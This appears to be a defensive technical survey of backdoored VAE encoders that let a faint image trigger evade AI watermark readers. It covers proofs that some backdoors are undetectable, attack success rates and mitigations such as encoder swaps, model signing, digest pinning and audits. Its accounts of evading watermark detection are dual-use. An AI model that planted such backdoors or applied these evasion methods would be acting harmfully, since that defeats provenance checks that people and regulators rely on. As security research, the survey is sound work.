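The encoder in this example would be useless for ordinary work, because the decoder would restore the wrong picture every time. For a backdoored encoder, a paired comparison on clean images would give a correlation close to 1, whatever the encoder does to triggered ones. The defender's options therefore depend on what they have:

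| | With a reference encoder | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| With a triggered image | Compare the two latents directly | Check whether the decoder restores the picture, which may miss small changes |
| With clean images only | Look for side effects on clean images, if there are any | Look for symptoms |

An auditor examining a new closed product before release usually has only clean images and no reference, and can't produce a triggered image by guessing. The trigger in the study by Liu and colleagues changes each of an image's 786,432 values by at most 8 levels in either direction. That leaves 17 possibilities per value, so the number of possible patterns has about 970,000 digits. Trigger inversion would be far more efficient than guessing, but it remains untested on this backdoor.

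Liu and colleagues also pooled their latent-space comparisons. The paired latents must differ, because the trigger changes the watermark reader's output and the reader receives only the encoder's latent from a picture.

### What undetectable means in cryptography

Cryptographers have asked whether a backdoor can pass every practical test, including those that nobody has invented yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the definitions that later work uses. It compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

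A test receives a classifier from one of the two procedures and either flags it or doesn't. Its advantage is

advantage = |P(it flags a backdoored classifier) − P(it flags a clean one)|

A test that flags 70 per cent of backdoored classifiers and 10 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.6, while one that flags everything has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test has more than a tiny advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying every possible key.

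A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with access to the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that black-box undetectable backdoors are possible in any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the owner of the key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

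This theorem is a serious problem for someone who can only use a model through a website. It matters less to a regulator who has the weights, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check inside the network. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that anyone who inspected the weights could easily discover the check.

The white-box theorems cover much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of random weights that stay fixed while training sets only the output layer. For hidden units that compute a cosine, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. For ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the proof assumes that no efficient method can find a group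 of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. An efficient test for either backdoor would therefore solve a problem that mathematicians believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this rules out spectral signatures too.

The attacker in these theorems uses the agreed training algorithm and data, and manipulates only the random numbers. A supplier could therefore prove that they trained the network as promised and still deliver a backdoor, unless the client also checked where the random numbers came from.

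But the white-box backdoors have weaknesses. Anyone who sees a single triggered input can work out how to trigger others. For the ReLU version, Eggen and colleagues note that a test's possible advantage shrinks as the network grows, but not as fast as cryptographers usually require. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the cosine version, people without the key can efficiently find manipulations that work even better, so the secret key gives its owner no real advantage.

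### Extending the proofs to larger networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks trained by any method. They assumed that suppliers obfuscate their networks before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand.

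Their proof requires one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated one, so honest suppliers have to obfuscate their networks too; otherwise an auditor can treat the obfuscation itself as suspicious. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that such obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use.

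Bogdanov and colleagues proved a different result for deep networks in July 2026. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even a test with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of Gaussian random numbers, which reduces n input values to m, and training doesn't change this layer.
- The remaining layers can't stretch or shrink distances by more than a fixed factor.
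- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as the pixel values of ordinary image files are.

If the first layer reduces n values to m, a test can flag backdoored networks more often than clean ones by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that reduces a million values to 10,000, this is √0.01 = 0.1, or about 10 percentage points. Someone with the key can change any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

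Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small network on pictures of clothes. They used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot so that its embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's embedding was.

Undetectability is harder to prove for ordinary trained networks, because the proof needs a precise description of what clean networks look like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) makes this point about the 2022 theorems, in which the clean weights come from a known random distribution. Its own proof concerns trained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues object that this proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has random noise added, rather than with the original itself. A defender who expects ordinary trained weights might notice the noise.

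Eggen and colleagues, who studied ResNet-18 and vision transformer classifiers, argue that detecting their backdoor would require telling two unknown distributions of weights apart. They conjecture that this is infeasible in practice but don't prove it. Because the distribution of clean weights is unknown, a defender can't compute what is normal, and a theorist can't prove that the backdoored weights are normal.

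### No detector works against every backdoor

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors that have no information about the attacker. In its model, the attacker replaces part of the training data, and somebody then trains the network in the usual way. The detector receives the trained network and some clean data, and must decide whether the training data contained a backdoor. Half of the networks have a backdoor, so random guessing gives an error rate of 1/2.

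They proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem: if the number of possible data items is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than guessing. This remains true if the detector also gets the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data. For a finite number K of possible items, an error rate of at most α is achievable only if the number of training examples N satisfies

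N ≥ ½ · log(2α) + √(¼ · (log 2α)² + (βK − 1) · log(1/(2α)))

where β controls how much the clean and backdoored data may overlap. At β = 0 they don't overlap at all.

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.5. For a small table with 1,000 possible rows, N has to be at least 28. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so K, the number of possible images, has about 7,400 digits. The minimum N then has about 3,700 digits, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

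A simple case shows why the numbers become so large. Suppose clean data are spread evenly over all possible images, while backdoored data are spread evenly over a randomly chosen half of them. If the defender doesn't know which half, the only clue is that repeated images are more common in the backdoored data than in the clean data. But there are so many possible images that no realistic dataset would contain a repeat.

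Real photographs aren't spread evenly over all possible images, and real backdoors aren't random subsets. The theorem requires one detector to handle every combination, including unrealistic ones. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations, and that published detectors have succeeded in some. They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker, openly or not. Looking for a symptom assumes that the attack produces it. This can be reasonable, but the results apply only to attackers who fit the assumption.

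Pichler and colleagues also found that almost all defences had been tested only on backdoored models. Without tests on clean models, a detector's false-alarm rate is unknown, so nobody can calculate its advantage.

### What triggered examples would change

Some attackers also face theoretical limits on what they can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of the training data. The network must learn from those labels which inputs count as triggered, so a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a network that recognises triggered inputs about as well.

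Such an attacker therefore can't train a working backdoor that the defender is unable to reconstruct, because a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the attacker's network to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

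Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the rule once the defender has examples. It doesn't help the defender find the first triggered input, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide one. The theorem also doesn't apply to attackers who choose the weights or the random numbers themselves. The supplier of a backdoored VAE encoder trains the network, so they control more than the labels.

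### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

If detection can be impossible, a defender might try to make backdoors harmless without looking for them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method never relies on the model's answer to the input in question. They illustrate it with a faulty calculator that adds and subtracts modulo n, so results wrap around after n − 1. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u, calculates x + u and y − u, and adds the two results. Suppose n is 100, x is 17, y is 25 and u is 60:

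1. 17 + 60 = 77.
2. 25 − 60 = −35, which is 65 modulo 100.
3. 77 + 65 = 142, which is 42 modulo 100.

The defender gets the correct answer without ever asking for 17 + 25, so a rigged answer to that question would have had no effect. If the calculator is wrong on a random 15 per cent of questions, all three steps are correct about 0.85³ = 61 per cent of the time. The defender repeats the procedure with different random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right.

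The same idea works for machine-learning models if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, and for yes-or-no answers that depend mainly on a few simple combinations of the inputs. The defender doesn't need the model's weights. Because the conditions concern only the task, an attacker can't evade the method by designing a cleverer backdoor. But nobody has a comparable rule for calculating one photograph's latent from the latents of other, randomly chosen photographs.

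Randomised smoothing, in which the defender averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input, needs less structure. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this neutralises a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near the one they care about, so that averaging gives the wrong answer too. The noise test in the watermark study doesn't show how well averaging over many noisy latents would work, because Liu and colleagues added noise only once per image.

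The 2024 paper also discusses the analysis by Christiano and colleagues, who found that defence is possible for some kinds of function and impossible for others. In their model, the attacker chooses the function and the data, but the input that the defender has to get right is picked at random. This model doesn't fit watermark evasion, where a user deliberately adds the trigger to an image.

### Why the theorems don't cover the VAE encoder

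None of these theorems shows that the backdoor in the study by Liu and colleagues is undetectable. The black-box theorem doesn't apply to an auditor who has the weights. The white-box theorems of 2022 require a hidden layer of untrained random weights, and the 2024 extension requires obfuscation, but a normal VAE encoder has neither. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns poisoned training data and detectors that have to work against every backdoor, so it doesn't imply that any particular detector will miss this one.

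The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues covers deep networks, but only those whose first layer is random and frozen, and a VAE encoder's first layer is trained. The theorem's backdoor also lets the owner of the key find very different inputs with nearly the same output, while watermark evasion requires the opposite effect, in which two nearly identical images have different latents.

On SDXL, the drop in clean Gaussian Shading detections suggests that the backdoored encoder isn't undetectable in the cryptographic sense. An auditor could check 100 clean watermarked images and flag the encoder if the watermark reader misses more than five. The auditor would then flag the backdoored encoder about 99 per cent of the time and the original about 0.3 per cent, an advantage of 0.99. The advantage would be smaller if honest fine-tuning causes a similar drop.

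This test would find nothing on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the PRC watermark, where there was no such drop, but that doesn't prove every other test would fail. Liu and colleagues name watermark-evading backdoors with cryptographic guarantees as a longer-term goal. To prove such a guarantee, they would first have to specify how an honest supplier trains a VAE encoder and what distribution of weights results, which nobody knows for ordinary trained networks.

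## What protects a pipeline when backdoor detectors find nothing?

Anyone reading a watermark can use a different encoder from the supplier's. Liu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 by replacing the backdoored encoder in the watermark reader with another of the same architecture. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the swap, and the true positive rate (TPR) after it, as percentages.

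| Watermark | ASR, backdoored encoder | ASR, replacement encoder | TPR, replacement encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 88.2 | 29.5 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian Shading | 86.0 | 35.2 | 98.9 |
| PRC | 100.0 | 31.6 | 100.0 |

Replacing the encoder helps because the backdoor is in the old encoder's weights, which the pipeline no longer uses. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether the supplier planted a backdoor. The replacement also adds almost no computing time, since the pipeline runs the encoder once per image and the denoiser about 50 times.

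Replacing a backdoored encoder with an untampered one does not fully stop the attack, because the trigger's change to the image also misleads encoders without a backdoor. Liu and colleagues measured this effect with the PRC watermark. When the trigger changed pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255, the watermark reader missed 31.6 per cent of the watermarks with the untampered encoder. It missed 14.8 per cent with a limit of 4 levels and 3.6 per cent with a limit of 2. With the backdoored encoder, it missed all of them at every strength. Replacing the encoder therefore removes nearly all of the attacker's benefit from a very faint trigger.

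Strengthening the trigger to mislead other encoders raised the attack success rate after the swap to between 55 and 62 per cent. Liu and colleagues therefore call the swap a meaningful mitigation but not a complete solution.

Even a perfect swap would only make the reader as secure as one that never had a backdoor. In the same study, a removal attack called Imprint hid the PRC watermark from the reader in 97 of 100 images without using a backdoor. The attack took almost three minutes per image and damaged the pictures much more than the trigger did.

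The swap probably shows what happens when the reader goes back to the original encoder. It replaced ft-MSE with ft-EMA, and these two public variants should have identical encoders. The ASR of 31.6 per cent for PRC also exactly matches the result for the untampered original. The trigger might work less well on a separately trained encoder, but the study doesn't test that.

### What hashes and signatures prove

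A defender who has chosen an encoder needs to make sure that the pipeline keeps using it. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the hash of the encoder file in use matches that of the chosen file, the two files are identical, but both could contain the same backdoor.

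A signature adds the publisher's identity. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works like this:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key.
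3. The user checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. The user computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

Verification fails if anyone has altered a file since the publisher signed it. The manifest can cover the text encoder, the denoiser and the VAE together, so an auditor can approve one exact combination. This would help against backdoors split between two components.

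*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes how the model was made, and a property claim might give a test score. Each claim is only as reliable as its signer. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. Early signing does not stop a supplier who plants a backdoor during training and then signs the model.

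*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the same limit for language models. Many people run compressed copies of these models, often made by someone other than the developer. Whoever makes a copy can sign a backdoored one as validly as a clean one.

A signature is still useful after somebody discovers a backdoor. It is evidence that the supplier published the backdoored file, so the supplier can't easily blame the website that distributed it.

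If the supplier might not be trustworthy, accepting only a file with a fixed hash, known as digest pinning, is safer than checking the signature alone. Suppose a regulator audits an encoder in March, and the supplier releases a backdoored version in April with a valid signature. A pipeline that accepts anything the supplier signs will accept the new version. If the regulator has required the pipeline to accept only the March file's hash, the pipeline will reject it.

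### Who signs and who checks

Some publishers had begun to sign their models by 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Another page of NVIDIA's documentation describes "complete coverage for all models" as an eventual goal, which is compatible with the first statement if the goal includes other companies' models. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls signing "an experimental feature".

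OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, automatically signed models when people uploaded them. The system recorded each signature in a public log. Such a log could help an auditor notice that a supplier had signed a second version of an encoder.

Signatures protect only users who check them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that companies sign models but checking them at deployment is still a manual task. His measurements suggest that the time this takes isn't the obstacle. Computing the hash while a model downloads added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent. He tested models of up to 140 gigabytes, far larger than a VAE.

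Kliukovkin proposes checking the files when a service starts, but points out that another program with access to them could change them afterwards. A regulator would therefore have to control the machine that reads the watermarks or repeat the check while the service is running.

### Public encoders and encoders with only one copy

The defender's options depend on whether a copy of the encoder exists outside the supplier's control.

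| Protection | Supplier claims to use a public encoder | Supplier trained the only encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | Shows any difference from the public file | Shows only changes since the audit |
| Checking a signature | Shows who published the file | Shows who published the file |
| Reading with another encoder | Use the public one | Train a compatible one first |
| Supervising the training | Not needed if the file is unchanged | Possible if it starts early enough |

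A supplier's file may differ from the public one for a harmless reason, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. The defender can then repeat the conversion on the public file and compare the results. Liu and Tsai tried this on compressed language models, which require a more complicated conversion. None of the 198 popular repositories they examined recorded all the information needed to repeat it. For four of them, they worked out two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. An exact match shows that the supplier converted the file honestly, but the public original could still have a backdoor.

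If the supplier fine-tuned a public encoder, the hashes won't match and no simple conversion will explain the difference. The defender can still read watermarks with the public original and check that the true positive rate stays high. This is essentially what happened in the swap test.

A supplier might also claim to have trained an encoder from scratch when it is a modified copy of a public one. Cisco has released a tool that checks the weights of two models for signs of common origin. Some of these signs survive fine-tuning, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The tool is for transformers, so it would need adapting for the convolutional encoders in these generators. If it found a public ancestor, the defender could use that encoder in place of the supplier's.

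When the supplier trained the only encoder, the defender can't replace it with one from another generator, because the denoiser works only with the kind of latent it was trained on. Flux's latents have sixteen channels, so they don't fit Stable Diffusion, which uses four. SDXL also uses four channels, but its encoder represents pictures differently.

The defender could instead train a new encoder to fit the supplier's decoder. The generator can supply the training data, because the defender knows the exact latent z from which the decoder D made each image. The new encoder E′ learns to minimise

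average of ‖E′(D(z)) − z‖²

If the defender trains a new encoder from random weights, the supplier's encoder plays no part in the training and can't pass on its backdoor. The defender would still depend on the supplier's decoder, and would need to include compressed and resized images in the training data so that the new encoder could handle pictures from the internet. Liu and colleagues report no test of this approach, so it's unclear how many watermarks such an encoder would recover.

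### Trusted training and supervised training

Liu and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could train VAEs, or that regulators could supervise the whole training process, but they test neither proposal.

If a third party trains the VAE, it should do so before the supplier trains the denoiser, because the denoiser has to learn that VAE's latents. The main drawbacks are the computing required and the supplier's loss of control over part of the product. The closest evidence comes from the swap test, which used a replacement encoder that the supplier had not tampered with. It suggests that trusted training would stop the backdoor but still leave some altered images undetected. A shared encoder would also be an attractive target, because one dishonest employee could compromise many products, and attackers could design image changes that mislead the encoder in all of them.

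Under supervision, the supplier still trains the encoder but has to show how it was done. The regulator would have to check the code and the data, and also provide the random numbers or check where they came from, because in some networks a supplier can plant a backdoor through those numbers alone. The regulator should also record the encoder's hash at the end of training, before the supplier can fine-tune it in private.

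The most thorough check would be to repeat the training and see whether the weights match. Liu and Tsai found that changing one compiler setting could alter a compressed file, even though compression is much simpler than training. Two training runs could therefore produce different weights without any tampering, unless the regulator fixed the software and hardware very precisely.

Repeating only a random sample of training steps takes less computation than repeating them all, provided that the supplier saved the state before each one. Liu and Tsai note that if someone has tampered with m of N parts, the number of spot checks needed grows in proportion to N/m. A 95 per cent chance of catching at least one tampered part requires about 3N/m checks. If a supplier tampered with 100 of 100,000 training steps, the regulator would have to repeat about 3,000, or 3 per cent of the run. This assumes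 that repeating an honest step gives the same result and that the supplier can't predict which steps the regulator will choose.

A generator without a VAE wouldn't need a trusted encoder. Liu and colleagues mention pMF, which generates pixels directly in a single step. But they say researchers have done little work on watermarks for such generators, so switching to one would currently mean giving up a well-studied way of tracing images.

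### Making the encoder less sensitive

Adversarial training could reduce what remains after a swap. At each training step, the trainer searches for a small change d that moves the encoder's latent as far as possible, then adjusts the encoder's weights w to reduce that movement:

minimise over w: average of max ‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖², with every value in d limited to a few levels

The trainer must also keep the restored pictures accurate, because an encoder that returned the same latent for every image would satisfy this objective perfectly. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long as usual.

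Liu and colleagues recommend adversarial training but do not report testing it on an encoder. Their closest result is discouraging, because the related method I-BAU damaged watermark reading, but another version might do better.

An encoder might be able to ignore the trigger and still let the decoder restore pictures accurately. Based on the study's numbers, the original VAE changes a picture by about 4.5 levels (root mean square) when it encodes and decodes it, while the trigger changes a picture by about 5.1. An encoder that ignored the trigger would return the same latent for a picture and its triggered copy, so the decoder would restore both identically. At least one restored picture would then be wrong by 2.6 levels or more, but that minimum is below the VAE's usual error. These numbers don't show whether the latent would remain accurate enough for reading watermarks.

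Adversarial training helps only if the person doing it is honest. A malicious supplier could make an encoder resistant to every small change except the trigger. Even an honestly trained encoder might fail on larger changes or different kinds of change, such as a slight rotation.

### Running two encoders and comparing the results

A defender could check every image with both the supplier's encoder and another one, and flag it if only one of them detects a watermark. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but their swap results give a rough idea of how well it would work. With PRC, the backdoored encoder missed the watermark in every triggered image and the replacement missed it in 31.6 per cent, so the check would have flagged the other 68.4 per cent. For the other two watermarks, the published rates give only a range, because they don't show how often both encoders missed the same image. The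 table gives the percentage of watermarked images that would be flagged, assuming that both rates come from the same images.

| Watermark | Triggered images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 58.7 to 82.3 | 0.7 to 12.3 |
| Gaussian Shading | 50.8 to 78.8 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| PRC | 68.4 | 0 |

False alarms could be a serious problem if triggers are rare. If ten of 10,000 images with Gaussian Shading were triggered, the defender could expect five to eight correct alarms and as many as 240 false ones. With PRC, there would be about seven correct alarms and probably few or no false ones.

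A defender who trusts the second encoder can use it alone to read the watermark. Running the supplier's encoder as well helps reveal whether the supplier cheated, since a flagged image may contain the trigger. That would give the defender the triggered example that most other tests lack. The comparison takes about twice as much computing because it reverses the diffusion twice per image.

Two encoders can also be useful when the defender fully trusts neither. If the defender accepts a watermark found by either encoder's reader, a trigger would have to make both readers miss it. This fails if both encoders have the same backdoor or if the altered image causes both readers to miss the watermark for other reasons. The rate of false detections could also rise, at most to the sum of the two readers' rates.

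Comparing the latents directly, as in the earlier paired comparison, might be more sensitive than comparing two yes-or-no results, because it could flag an image even if both readers missed the watermark. The defender would first have to measure how much the two encoders normally differ on clean images, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

### Testing the encoder on the job it does

Developers usually judge a VAE by how well it reconstructs pictures, but a watermark reader needs an accurate latent. A VAE can therefore get a good reconstruction score and still produce latents that are too inaccurate for the reader. In the study, the backdoor barely changed the reconstruction score but clearly lowered the true positive rate (TPR) on SDXL. However, the reconstruction test may have used a different generator, because its sample pictures come from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The two results therefore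 don't prove that a single encoder passed one test and failed the other.

The task test takes little compute. An auditor generates 1,000 watermarked images and reads the watermarks back, which requires about 100,000 denoiser runs at 50 steps in each direction. If a reference encoder is available, the auditor should read the same images with both encoders.

Using the same images is important because the rates in the study may not be directly comparable. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the replacement encoder had a TPR of 94.2 per cent for Tree-Ring and 98.9 per cent for Gaussian Shading. The replacement seems to be identical to the original encoder, and if so, its rates should have matched the original's 96.8 and 95.9 per cent. Instead, they are much closer to the backdoored encoder's 93.5 and 98.7 per cent. The small differences between the original and backdoored encoders on this generator may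 therefore come from different test images or settings rather than the backdoor.

The same principle applies to text encoders. Semantic drift may affect only a few topics or styles, so auditors can test many narrow ones. A backdoor without side effects would pass testing in either kind of encoder, as the one on Stable Diffusion 2.1 did with the PRC watermark.

An auditor could make the task test harder by adding trigger inversion, a still untested search for one pattern that hides the watermark in many images. The measurements with weaker triggers suggest limiting the search to changes of 2 levels, because at that strength the trigger hid very few watermarks from the clean encoder. But those measurements cover only one trigger, and a search might find a more effective pattern even for a clean encoder, so the auditor would first have to run the same search on several clean encoders.
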